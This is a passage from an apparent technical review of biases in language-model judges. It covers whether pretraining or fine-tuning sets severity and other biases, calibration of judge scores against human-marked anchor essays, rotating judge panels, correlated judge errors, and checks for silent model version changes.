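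They chose this pair because the original fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. One test measures belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, fine-tuning had moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. If the fine-tuning data caused these shifts, swapping the datasets between the models should reverse the sign of each model's score.

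Each of the 32 bias scores compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, the neutral version asks a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model that then chooses a higher share than in the neutral version gets a positive score. Thirty of the biases came from a collection with 1,000 test cases per bias.

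These are decision biases rather than rater effects, since none of the models graded any work. The list includes a "halo effect", but that item tests whether one good trait sways a decision in a scenario.

The table gives four of the scores, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | .52 | .47 | .13 | .11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −.20 | −.23 | .08 | .10 |
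| "Halo effect" | .31 | .12 | .00 | .11 |
| Negativity | −.20 | .28 | −.19 | .09 |

Framing and belief bias clearly follow the base model. Negativity bias, giving bad news too much weight, seems to follow the fine-tuning data. But that pattern may be due to chance, because three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 gave negativity scores of −.03, −.68 and .10. The second run alone would have suggested a strong bias that the other two do not support.

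To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points group better by base model or by dataset. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the other models in its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means almost no grouping. Grouping by base model scored .104, grouping by dataset .028, and grouping at random .014. With separate scores for each scenario, the figures were .066, .034 and .006.

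The base model scores higher in both comparisons, but .104 is a low score. On average, two models with the same base were 1.18 units apart, only 11% less than the 1.33 units between two models with different bases.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how much the base model and the fine-tuning data each matter. The squared differences in the 32 scores add up to about 0.70 when only the data change and 0.89 when only the base changes. The variation among seeds suggests that chance contributes about 0.40 to each sum, which leaves 0.31 for the data and 0.49 for the base. The base model therefore mattered roughly 1.6 times as much as the data, though three seeds per combination make that ratio uncertain. This supports the conclusion that pretraining is the main source of these biases, but not the researchers' further claim that fine-tuning makes only "minor adjustments".

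The method of fine-tuning also affected the size of the bias. To save computing time, the researchers used LoRA and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their version of Flan-T5 averaged a belief bias of .10 on valid arguments, compared with .50 for the original, which has the same base model.

LoRA trains only added parameters, so it might exaggerate the influence of the base model. To check this, Itzhak and colleagues analysed six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. These also grouped by base model, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the main result, although six is a small sample.

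### Answers that survive rewording

Fine-tuning may leave some of a model's biases unchanged and create others. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found signs of this in Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training. They asked the model 4,442 open questions, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They also asked each question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

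A question counted as biased if more than 65% of the direct answers were the same. The bias was deep if the model also usually gave that answer in the everyday settings, and shallow if it did not. At the SFT stage, the model chose the monarch butterfly every time it was asked directly and in 93% of the everyday settings.

| Stage | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
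| After SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets most deep biases, while later training adds shallow ones. But individual answers can change even when the total stays steady. After SFT, the favourite answer matched the base model's in 62.3% of cases among the deepest biases and 20.7% among the shallowest, so over a third of the favourite answers were new even among the deepest biases.

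The researchers also tried to make the answers more varied. More fine-tuning lowered the rate of deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and of shallow ones by 10.3, which they interpret as evidence that deep biases are harder to remove. But if the rates started at the SFT model's 10.8% and 25.0%, fine-tuning removed about two fifths of each kind. Rewriting the prompt, however, left a larger share of the deep biases in place than of the shallow ones. So deep biases are often inherited and perhaps harder to remove, but fine-tuning can remove many of them.

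Choosing a favourite butterfly is very different from marking an essay, so the finding may not carry over to grading. If grading habits do behave similarly, severity that persists when the rubric is reworded would be more likely to come from the base model than severity that appears under only one wording. This is a guess, but it is another reason to measure severity under several rubrics before looking for its origin.

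*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that social stereotypes were also steady late in training. A small model, OLMo 2 1B, had a stereotype score of .591 after SFT, .599 after DPO and .594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. The last stage rewarded correct answers to tasks that a program can check, so there was little reason to expect it to change stereotypes.

### Values that reward models inherit

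Christian and colleagues first tested finished models and then ran a controlled experiment. The finished models were ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Each scored 263 words as answers to 54 questions about the best or worst thing in the world. Some of the words, such as "success" and "skills", express agency, which concerns a person's own goals. Others, such as "love" and "friends", express communion, which concerns relationships.

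When ranking words for "the best thing", the Llama models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just a liking for certain words. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

Different developers had trained the ten models on different data. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion, so size could also have affected the results. The researchers therefore trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings.

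Training used the standard loss for pairs of responses:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}})}}$$

Here $r_{\text{better}}$ and $r_{\text{worse}}$ are the rewards for the response people preferred and the other one. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the better response is 2 points ahead, it is 0.13. The loss depends only on the pairs in the data, so if few of them compare values such as love and freedom, training puts little pressure on the model to change how it ranks those values.

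On the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints and leveled off about a third of the way through training, without closing. Each model had moved toward the other. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

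More data further narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. In a series of models trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. The same amount did not close the gap between a model based on Qwen and either of the others. On the Skywork data, the Qwen model's preference for communion did not shrink and may have grown.

A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group added a training term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. This case therefore doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few to change a reward model's values.

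Given these results, "hardly moved" is too strong as a general description. Ordinary preference data moved the values in every Llama and Gemma run, sometimes almost far enough to remove the difference. How far they moved depended on the base model, the amount of data and the training method. However, the researchers appear to have trained only one model for each combination, so they can't separate the effect of the base model from chance, which cross-tuning can do. They also tracked the changes during training with only one question.

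Christian and colleagues also report much stronger evidence that these habits can be changed, from a test of one of their measures. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer was one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "duty". After 50 passes through the data, the model answered all nine held-out questions with one of the ten words. Those questions were close rewordings of the training questions, and the test used a language model that gives answers, not a reward model that scores them. Even so, a few hundred examples about the habit itself overrode it, which hundreds of thousands of general examples had not done.

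The evidence that the values began in pretraining is indirect, because all the new reward models started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. To trace the difference further back, the researchers compared the probabilities that the original pretrained models assigned to the same words. The pretrained Llama model already ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the pretrained Gemma model did. This makes an origin in pretraining likely, but training reward models directly from the pretrained versions would test it better.

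### The same judge at every stage of training

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it judges. They compared checkpoints from different stages of training in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. OLMo-2 has public checkpoints after pretraining, SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. Zephyr starts from the Mistral-7B base model and has checkpoints after SFT and DPO.

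The seven checkpoints wrote 1,389 usable short stories. To measure how predictable each story was, the study used a language model to compute the probability $p$ of each word or piece of a word, given the text before it. The surprise score is the average of $-\ln p$ over the story, so a predictable story has a low score. When a base model from the other family scored the stories, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories had surprise scores 7.0% to 9.2% lower than their base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories had scores 24% to 25% lower than their base model's.

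Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Like Li and colleagues, the researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word and averaged over both display orders. They then fitted

$$p = a + b\,\Delta S + c\,\Delta L$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first story, $\Delta S$ is the difference in surprise and $\Delta L$ is the difference in the logarithm of length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story.

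When the models judged which of two stories was better, OLMo-2's $b$ was −.057 for the base model and −.069 for the final one. The stories in a pair differed by 0.40 in surprise on average, so its preference for the more predictable story grew from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. Zephyr's $b$ went from +.024 to +.076, a shift away from predictable stories. These preferences changed very little, although the models' writing had changed a great deal.

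The estimates are imprecise because the study used only ten story prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated that the data are consistent with the preference for predictable stories growing by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in surprise. A large change is unlikely, but OLMo-2's small initial preference could have doubled without the study detecting it.

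#### Checking that the judge can judge

Before interpreting any preference, the researchers tested whether each checkpoint could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs and its score was clearly above chance. This test guards against a problem in *Instructed to Bias*, where a model that can't do the task scores near zero and so appears to have no bias.

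| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is better |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40% | 98% |

The two base models passed on both questions, but every trained model failed on the one about creativity. Most of them chose the same display position every time. Zephyr after SFT preferred the scrambled words in 87% of pairs, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". A coding error made the other question read "The more better response is", but the two SFT judges also passed on it with the grammar corrected.

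Fine-tuning had therefore greatly changed how these judges responded to one criterion word but barely changed their response to another. A developer who tested the judges only with "better" would have missed this failure. It makes their creativity ratings hard to trust, although it involves scrambled text, which real students rarely submit, and the judges still gave varied answers about real pairs of stories.

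#### Preferences that grew

Some other preferences changed more than the preference for predictable writing. Under the "better" question, the effect of length, $c$, went from +.071 to +.175 for Zephyr and from −.069 to −.158 for OLMo-2. Assuming the logarithm is natural, when one story is twice as long as another, Zephyr's preference for the longer story grew from about 5 percentage points to 12, and OLMo-2's preference for the shorter one grew from about 5 points to 11.

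Fine-tuning thus more than doubled the gap between the two families, from roughly 10 points to 23. The direction of each preference was already present in the base model, so it can fairly be described as set in pretraining.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the two families judged different stories and the researchers give no margins of error for these length effects. They also cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some long stories stop mid-sentence, and judges may give these lower scores because the ending is missing rather than because of their length.

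Sensitivity to display order also grew. When judges chose the more creative of two stories, swapping the order changed the probability of choosing a given story by .15 on average in both base models, .37 in the final OLMo-2 model and .21 in the final Zephyr model. The trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general, which could explain part of the increase.

#### Predictability and training stage

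In every pair, the two stories came from different stages of the writer's training. Later stages wrote more predictably, so a judge that prefers predictable stories would make nearly the same choices as one that prefers stories from later stages. When the researchers added the stage difference to the regression, OLMo-2's slopes changed sign after training. They therefore report only that they did not detect the predicted growth, and make no claim about which kind of story the judges prefer.

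A better test would use two stories from the same checkpoint that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make such pairs with the final Zephyr model. Asking it for improbable stories did not make them less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did, but in a blind reading of four of these stories, one scored 2 out of 5 for coherence. Some of the stories chosen because they were naturally less predictable also contradicted themselves. The researchers stopped before running any judges on these pairs, because a judge that rejected the less predictable stories might have been right.

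### A few hundred labels can reverse a preference

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, fine-tuned four judges with LoRA on 256 human labels to change how the models judge, which none of the training in the stage-by-stage study aimed to do. They used three sets of paired responses. In one of these, the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer in each pair looks like the better one.

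| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After fine-tuning on 256 labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | .437 | .881 |
| JudgeBench | .547 | .537 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | .667 | .753 |

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data took the judges from worse than guessing to mostly right on LLMBar, reversing a strong preference for answers that look good. This suggests that fine-tuning can substantially change what a judge rewards.

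The judges could have gained most of their accuracy by learning to prefer shorter answers, since a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on the same part of LLMBar. The gain therefore does not mean that they became much better at evaluating answers. On JudgeBench, where length predicts the labels barely better than chance, fine-tuning did not help at all. Training on labels can change how a judge weighs a property much more easily than it can teach the judge to recognise a correct answer.

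The benefit also depends on how consistent the labels are. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on 256 labels per dataset had little effect, perhaps because no single shift in preference would have suited all the datasets.

Some of the information the judges needed was already in the models. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations that judges produce while reading a pair. With the same 256 labels, and without changing the judges, the probe reached .774 accuracy on LLMBar. In a larger test with 50 judges, a more detailed probe reached .846. It still reached .686 after the researchers removed the influence of length, position, formatting and similar features, compared with .507 for randomly shuffled labels. A judge's habitual verdict can therefore differ from the one its pretrained knowledge supports, and fine-tuning may work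 partly by changing which of the two it gives.

Fine-tuning can also make a judge less accurate. The researchers updated every parameter of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy fell from .700 to .659, mostly because accuracy on safety comparisons dropped from .716 to .569. Accuracy on the other three benchmarks combined rose from .690 to .715. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings, so a more careful attempt might have avoided the loss. Even so, the result is further evidence that a judge's behaviour is not fixed after pretraining.

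### Severity and halo remain untested

None of these experiments measured severity or halo. Sunkavalli estimated both only for finished judges, including successive versions of hosted judges. No study seems to have estimated either effect at successive checkpoints of one open model, so the claim that pretraining sets severity and halo, and that fine-tuning hardly changes them, is untested.

Open families such as OLMo-2 make the test possible. A researcher could give every checkpoint the same essays, for which trusted marks exist, read the probability $p_k$ of each possible mark $k$, and calculate the expected mark, $\sum_k k\,p_k$. This would work for both base and fine-tuned models, but the researcher would also need to check that each model can mark competently. A model that understands nothing about an essay might give every mark from 1 to 6 the same probability, so its expected mark would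 be 3.5 for every essay. If the trusted marks averaged 4.2, the model would appear to be 0.7 of a grade too severe, and this apparent severity would disappear once it learned to mark.

Tracking one model family through training would show when its severity changes, but not whether the base model or the data caused the change. To find the cause, a researcher would need to fine-tune each of at least two base models on a harshly marked and a leniently marked version of the same essays, using several seeds and more than one wording of the rubric.

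Severity may be easier to change than the values in reward models, because marked essays show directly how high the marks should be, whereas general preference data contain little about love and freedom. Halo may be harder to change, because the human marks used for fine-tuning can contain halo themselves, and a judge that learned from them perfectly would learn the raters' halo too.

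## Tests of correction by calibration, panels and version checks

Severity needs correcting when scores are compared with a pass mark or when a trend spans several judges or versions of a judge. For example, students will seem to improve if their school switches to a more lenient judge. Severity doesn't affect a ranking if one judge scores everything and its offset is constant.

In practice the offset often isn't constant. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench questions and score all the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 scored Qwen 2.5 7B's answers 1.04 points below the five judges' average, Gemini 3 Flash's 0.55 below and its own only 0.05 below. GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, while the five judges' average put Gemini narrowly first. Adding the same number to all of GPT-5.2's scores would not change how it ranks the models.

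Developers also rank the judges themselves by how well they agree with human marks. In the test described earlier, Sunkavalli found no detectable change in that ranking after correcting for severity. The largest reversal was .029 in kappa, below the threshold of .107.

The five best judges had kappas between .336 and .367 on the essays used for the comparison, and the differences between them are much smaller than the test could detect. Real differences of that size may still exist, but a lead of .01 or .02 is not a good reason for a developer to choose one judge over another.

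### Two ways to calibrate a judge

Calibration uses an anchor set to convert a judge's marks to the human scale. In this invented example, a judge and a trusted panel mark four anchor essays out of 100.

| Panel's mark | Judge's mark | With mean offset | With linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 45 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 65 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| 85 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The panel's average is 60 and the judge's is 50, so the mean offset adds 10 to every mark. That corrects the average but still gives the best essay 15 marks too few, because the judge's marks are too close together. The linear adjustment also spreads the marks out. The line that best fits these four essays is 2 × the judge's mark − 40, and it puts every essay within 5 marks of the panel's mark.

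The good result was measured on the same essays used to fit the line, so it proves little. Sunkavalli ran a fairer test on the Brazilian essays by fitting each correction on anchor essays and measuring the error on 400 others, with 200 random splits. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over the 12 judges. Sunkavalli added these tests after registering the study, so they are exploratory.

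| Correction | Anchor essays | Error on other essays (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays gave most of the benefit. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between judge and human from essay to essay, the expected error after a mean offset from $n$ anchors is

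$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

With $s$ at 159.5 points, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the table. Even with unlimited anchors, the error would be about 160 points. Giving every essay the average mark would produce an error of about 180, the standard deviation of the human marks. The uncorrected judges did worse than that on average, and the corrected ones did only modestly better. Some of the remaining error comes from the human marks, since each essay has only one set.

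Equipercentile matching gives an essay the human mark at the same percentile, so the judge's top tenth of essays receive marks from the humans' top tenth. Sunkavalli attributes its larger error to overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation that would apply with any number of anchors. The judges' marks correlate at only about .5 with the human marks. The line with the smallest error therefore pulls marks toward the average, so that an essay one standard deviation above the judge's average ends up about half a standard deviation above the human average. Equipercentile matching keeps the full spread, which also keeps the judge's mistakes at full size. For a human standard deviation of 180 and a correlation of .515, the average for these judges, the expected errors are

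$$180\sqrt{1-.515^2} = 154 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 180\sqrt{2(1-.515)} = 177$$

These nearly match the measured 154 and 178. If this explanation is right, the correction with the smallest error also produces marks with about half the spread of human marks, and very few students would receive a top grade. An exam board might reasonably accept a larger error to avoid that.

### At the pass mark

Sunkavalli tested calibration at a pass mark of 600 with Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges. Before correction, 56% of all essays were wrongful fails, which passed by the human mark but failed by the judge's, and 1% were wrongful passes. Correcting the judge's scores by the mean offset from 100 anchors cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%.

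Adding a large number of points to every mark passes most of the students who had failed unfairly, but it also passes some weak essays. The total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%. The linear adjustment gave the same result, and equipercentile matching gave 14% wrongful passes and 14% wrongful fails. A school that considers wrongful passes worse than wrongful fails could add fewer points, but no offset would make Nova Lite accurate. It had the lowest correlation with the human marks of all 12 judges, so others might do better. Sunkavalli still concludes that none of them should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

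Shifting all the marks by a mean offset, or adjusting them linearly with a positive slope, leaves the essays in the same order, so a judge that overrates long essays will still overrate them after calibration. Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce halo, and reweighting attributes can change what a judge rewards in comparisons, but both change more than the scale of the marks.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) calibrated four model judges against people's ratings of their own recorded conversations with strangers. They measured how far a judge's scores would have to move, on average, to have the same distribution as the human ratings. This distance can shrink without the judge agreeing any better with people about individual conversations. Matching the mean and standard deviation on 32 carefully chosen anchor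 conversations cut the distance from 0.69 to 0.48 on other conversations. Matching the highest and lowest scores instead increased it, because two extreme anchors then determine the whole correction.

Züfle and colleagues then applied the same corrections to the judges' scores for 200 calls about flight bookings, most of them with AI agents. The average distance between the judges' distributions of overall scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29, so the judges now seemed to use one scale. But calibration did not make them any better at the task. Most were no better at picking the more successful call than a rule that always picks the shorter one, which was right 65% of the time. People agreed with one another 84% of the time.

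### How many anchors are enough

Züfle and colleagues recommend 32 anchors (human-rated items), but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that linear rescaling gave no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40. Including the same items in the prompt as examples worked better than rescaling. Sunkavalli's judges improved on average with ten anchors.

Much of this disagreement could come from the size of the offset. Without correction, the expected squared error is $s^2 + b^2$, where $b$ is the judge's true offset. With a mean offset from $n$ anchors, it is $s^2 + s^2/n$. Correction therefore helps, on average, only if

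$$n > \frac{s^2}{b^2}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 189 points below the human marks, with an $s$ of about 153, so correcting with even one anchor would be better than not correcting. Nova 2 Lite was only 23 points below, with an $s$ of about 163. It would need about 50 anchors before the correction helped more than it hurt. With ten, random error in the estimated offset would probably make its marks worse.

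*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) measured how many essays it takes to detect a judge's bias. It tested five open-weight models on three large essay collections and increased the sample in steps of five until the 95% interval for the average bias excluded zero.

| Collection | Median | 90th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, six criteria | 5 | 5 | 85 |
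| DREsS, three criteria | 5 | 176 | 650 |
| ASAP 2.0, one overall mark | 10 | 176 | 1,460 |

No bias was detected in two of the 60 DREsS combinations of model, criterion, prompt and data split. Needing many essays to detect a bias is mostly a good sign, because smaller biases take more essays to detect. Llama 3.1 70B with a full rubric on ASAP 2.0 needed 1,460 essays, and its average bias there was only −0.05 on a six-point scale.

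Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting such biases with small sets of human-marked essays, but they did not test the corrections on other essays. Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than measuring it well. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar an average of 1.04 points too low on the five-point ELLIPSE scale, and five essays were enough to detect this. The published kappa and standard deviations imply that its error varied by about 0.6 points from essay to essay, so a correction estimated from five essays could easily be wrong by half a point. Each criterion also needs its own correction, since the model's bias on cohesion was only −0.12.

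Averages are easier to correct than individual marks because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares two ways to correct them. One models how often the judge gives each kind of wrong verdict. The other is prediction-powered inference. Its simplest form takes the judge's average mark over all the work and adds the average difference between human and judge marks (human minus judge) on a small set marked by both.

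How much this helps depends on how well the judge's marks match the human marks. With 100 anchors and very many other essays, a typical judge from Sunkavalli's audit would give a standard error of about 160/√100, or 16 points. Averaging the 100 human marks without the judge would give 180/√100, or 18 points, so the machine marks add very little to the estimate of the average.

### Correcting the people who mark the anchors

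Calibration moves a judge's scores toward those of whoever marked the anchors. If half the anchors come from an examiner who marks a full grade too low, the correction will make the judge half a grade too harsh. Two of the trained raters in Eckes's German exam differed by about a quarter of the scale, so this could be a serious problem.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used the many-facet Rasch model to adjust human ratings of news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, and fifteen trained raters had scored them from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Weighted kappa between the raters was only .31 to .50, depending on the quality.

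The model T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its scores from severe raters, including one who also kept to the middle of the scale, so its raw average may have understated its quality.

The new ranking is uncertain, though, because the researchers could not estimate a single model for all 19 sources and fitted a separate one for each. Each fit has its own zero point, so a difference in adjusted quality between two sources may partly reflect a difference in zero points. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. It is stronger evidence for checking anchor raters for severity than for the particular ranking.

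Like any Rasch analysis, the adjustment works only if the raters score some of the same pieces. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters for each piece.

### Spreading the work among judges

A developer who needs only a model's average score can reduce the effect of severity without human marks by rotating several judges, a method Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge. With five judges and 80 questions, the developer shuffles the questions and gives the first answer to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, returning to judge 1 after judge 5. Each judge scores 16 answers, so the total is 80 scores, the same as with one judge. If the model writes five answers to each question, each judge can score one of them.

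Every judge then has equal weight in the average, so their offsets from the panel's average cancel. The table shows the calculation for Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, with 80 questions and five scores per question. Zhu and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.947 for the judges' offsets, 0.266 for differences between answers to the same question, and 1.486 for everything else. The calculation leaves out differences between questions, which affect all four designs equally.

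| Design | Variance of the model's average score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 0.947 + (0.266 + 1.486)/400 = 0.951 | 0.98 |
| A random judge for each answer | (0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486)/400 = 0.0067 | 0.08 |
| All five judges score the same answer | (5 × 0.266 + 1.486)/400 = 0.0070 | 0.08 |
| Five answers, judges in rotation | (0.266 + 1.486)/400 = 0.0044 | 0.07 |

With one judge, adding questions or repeats leaves the 0.947 unchanged. Random assignment divides it by 400, and rotation removes it. Having all five judges score the same answer also removes it, but then the developer samples only one answer to each question. Most of the benefit comes from using several judges, and rotating them instead of assigning them at random adds a small improvement at no extra cost.

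The choice of design also affects which model comes first. When one judge scored everything, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated evaluations. The rate was 33% with random assignment, 27% with all five judges on each answer and 20% with rotation. With ten times as many scores, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotation but stayed at about half for a single judge. The rates were high partly because the panel's averages for the top two models, Gemini and GPT-5.2, differ by only 0.03 points. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations with larger gaps between models, all three multi-judge designs produced the same winner as the full panel every time.

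Rotation is unsuitable for giving marks to individual students, because each student's mark would still depend on one judge's severity. A school would have to calibrate each judge first or have several judges mark every essay. The earlier calculation projected a reliability of .88 with five judges marking every essay.

### When shared errors defeat a panel

Zhu and colleagues measured success by how closely each design matched the average of all five judges, so their results can't show whether that average is right. In Kiuchi and colleagues' counselling study, all four models overrated the sessions. Rotating among them would have given a very stable average that was about 1.5 points too high.

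Judges can also make the same mistakes on the same items, even without a shared offset. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. As the panel grows, this approaches a limit of $1/\bar\phi$. At a correlation of .4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of 1,000 items. In two sets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

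| Set | Error correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | .391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | .354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | .328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on the whole set.

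The comparison between the panel and the best judge somewhat favours the judge, because Kohli used the same items to pick the best judge and to compare it with the panel. A developer without correct answers would not know which judge to choose, and a panel at least avoids choosing a bad one. But a developer with a few hundred trusted labels should check whether one good judge beats the panel before paying for nine judges.

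Other studies found less correlation among different judges, but still a substantial loss of independent evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of .206 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Sampling one judge several times is usually worse than using several different judges. Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of .66 to .71 among repeated verdicts from the MiniMax models and .94 to .97 from the Qwen3 models. By the formula, five verdicts are worth about 1.3 independent ones for MiniMax and 1.0 for Qwen3. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. These results favour adding different judges, but the gains shrink rapidly after the first few.

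### Noticing a new version

Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made the Brazilian students' average appear to fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even though their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. In a single use, the corrected difference would usually be within 13 points of the truth. It is much more precise than the average mark above, which had a standard error of 16 points, apparently because errors in the human marks cancel when both versions score the same anchors.

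A user first has to notice the change. Sunkavalli tested a simple check in which both versions score the same $m$ essays. For each essay, the user subtracts the old score from the new one, then compares the average difference $\bar d$ with its uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing the scores removes the differences in quality between essays. Suppose $s_d$ is 80 points. With 20 essays the standard error is 17.9, so a shift of 45 points gives a $t$ of 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level. A shift of 19 points gives only 1.1.

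With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version shifts in the audit. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays. The false alarm rate was 4% to 6%. Each score was an average of three runs, so a 20-essay check takes 60 calls per version. A user who scores each essay only once would need more essays for the same statistical power.

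Monitoring agreement with human marks was less efficient than the paired check. With 20 essays, a check based on kappa had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point Sonnet shift. It also doesn't show the direction or size of the shift, which the user needs for a new correction. The paired check needs no human marks, so a school can run it on any essays whose old scores it has kept.

Keeping those scores is essential because the old version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did during the audit. Pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of a general model name, prevents the provider from switching versions unannounced. It doesn't prevent the provider from retiring the pinned version, and it may not prevent changes in the software that runs the model.

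To detect unannounced model changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at three points during data collection. These checks showed that Sonnet 4 had become unavailable, but only because all 12 requests failed, which any user would have noticed. They detected no silent change in a working model, so the audit doesn't show how well the checks would detect one.

### A datasheet for judges

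Accuracy and kappa leave out much of what a user needs to know about a judge. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) propose a standard datasheet for judges that compare two responses. A judge's "dark current", named after the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness, is how often it picks a winner when the two responses are identical or empty. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 67% of such cases, and two larger Qwen2.5 models never did.

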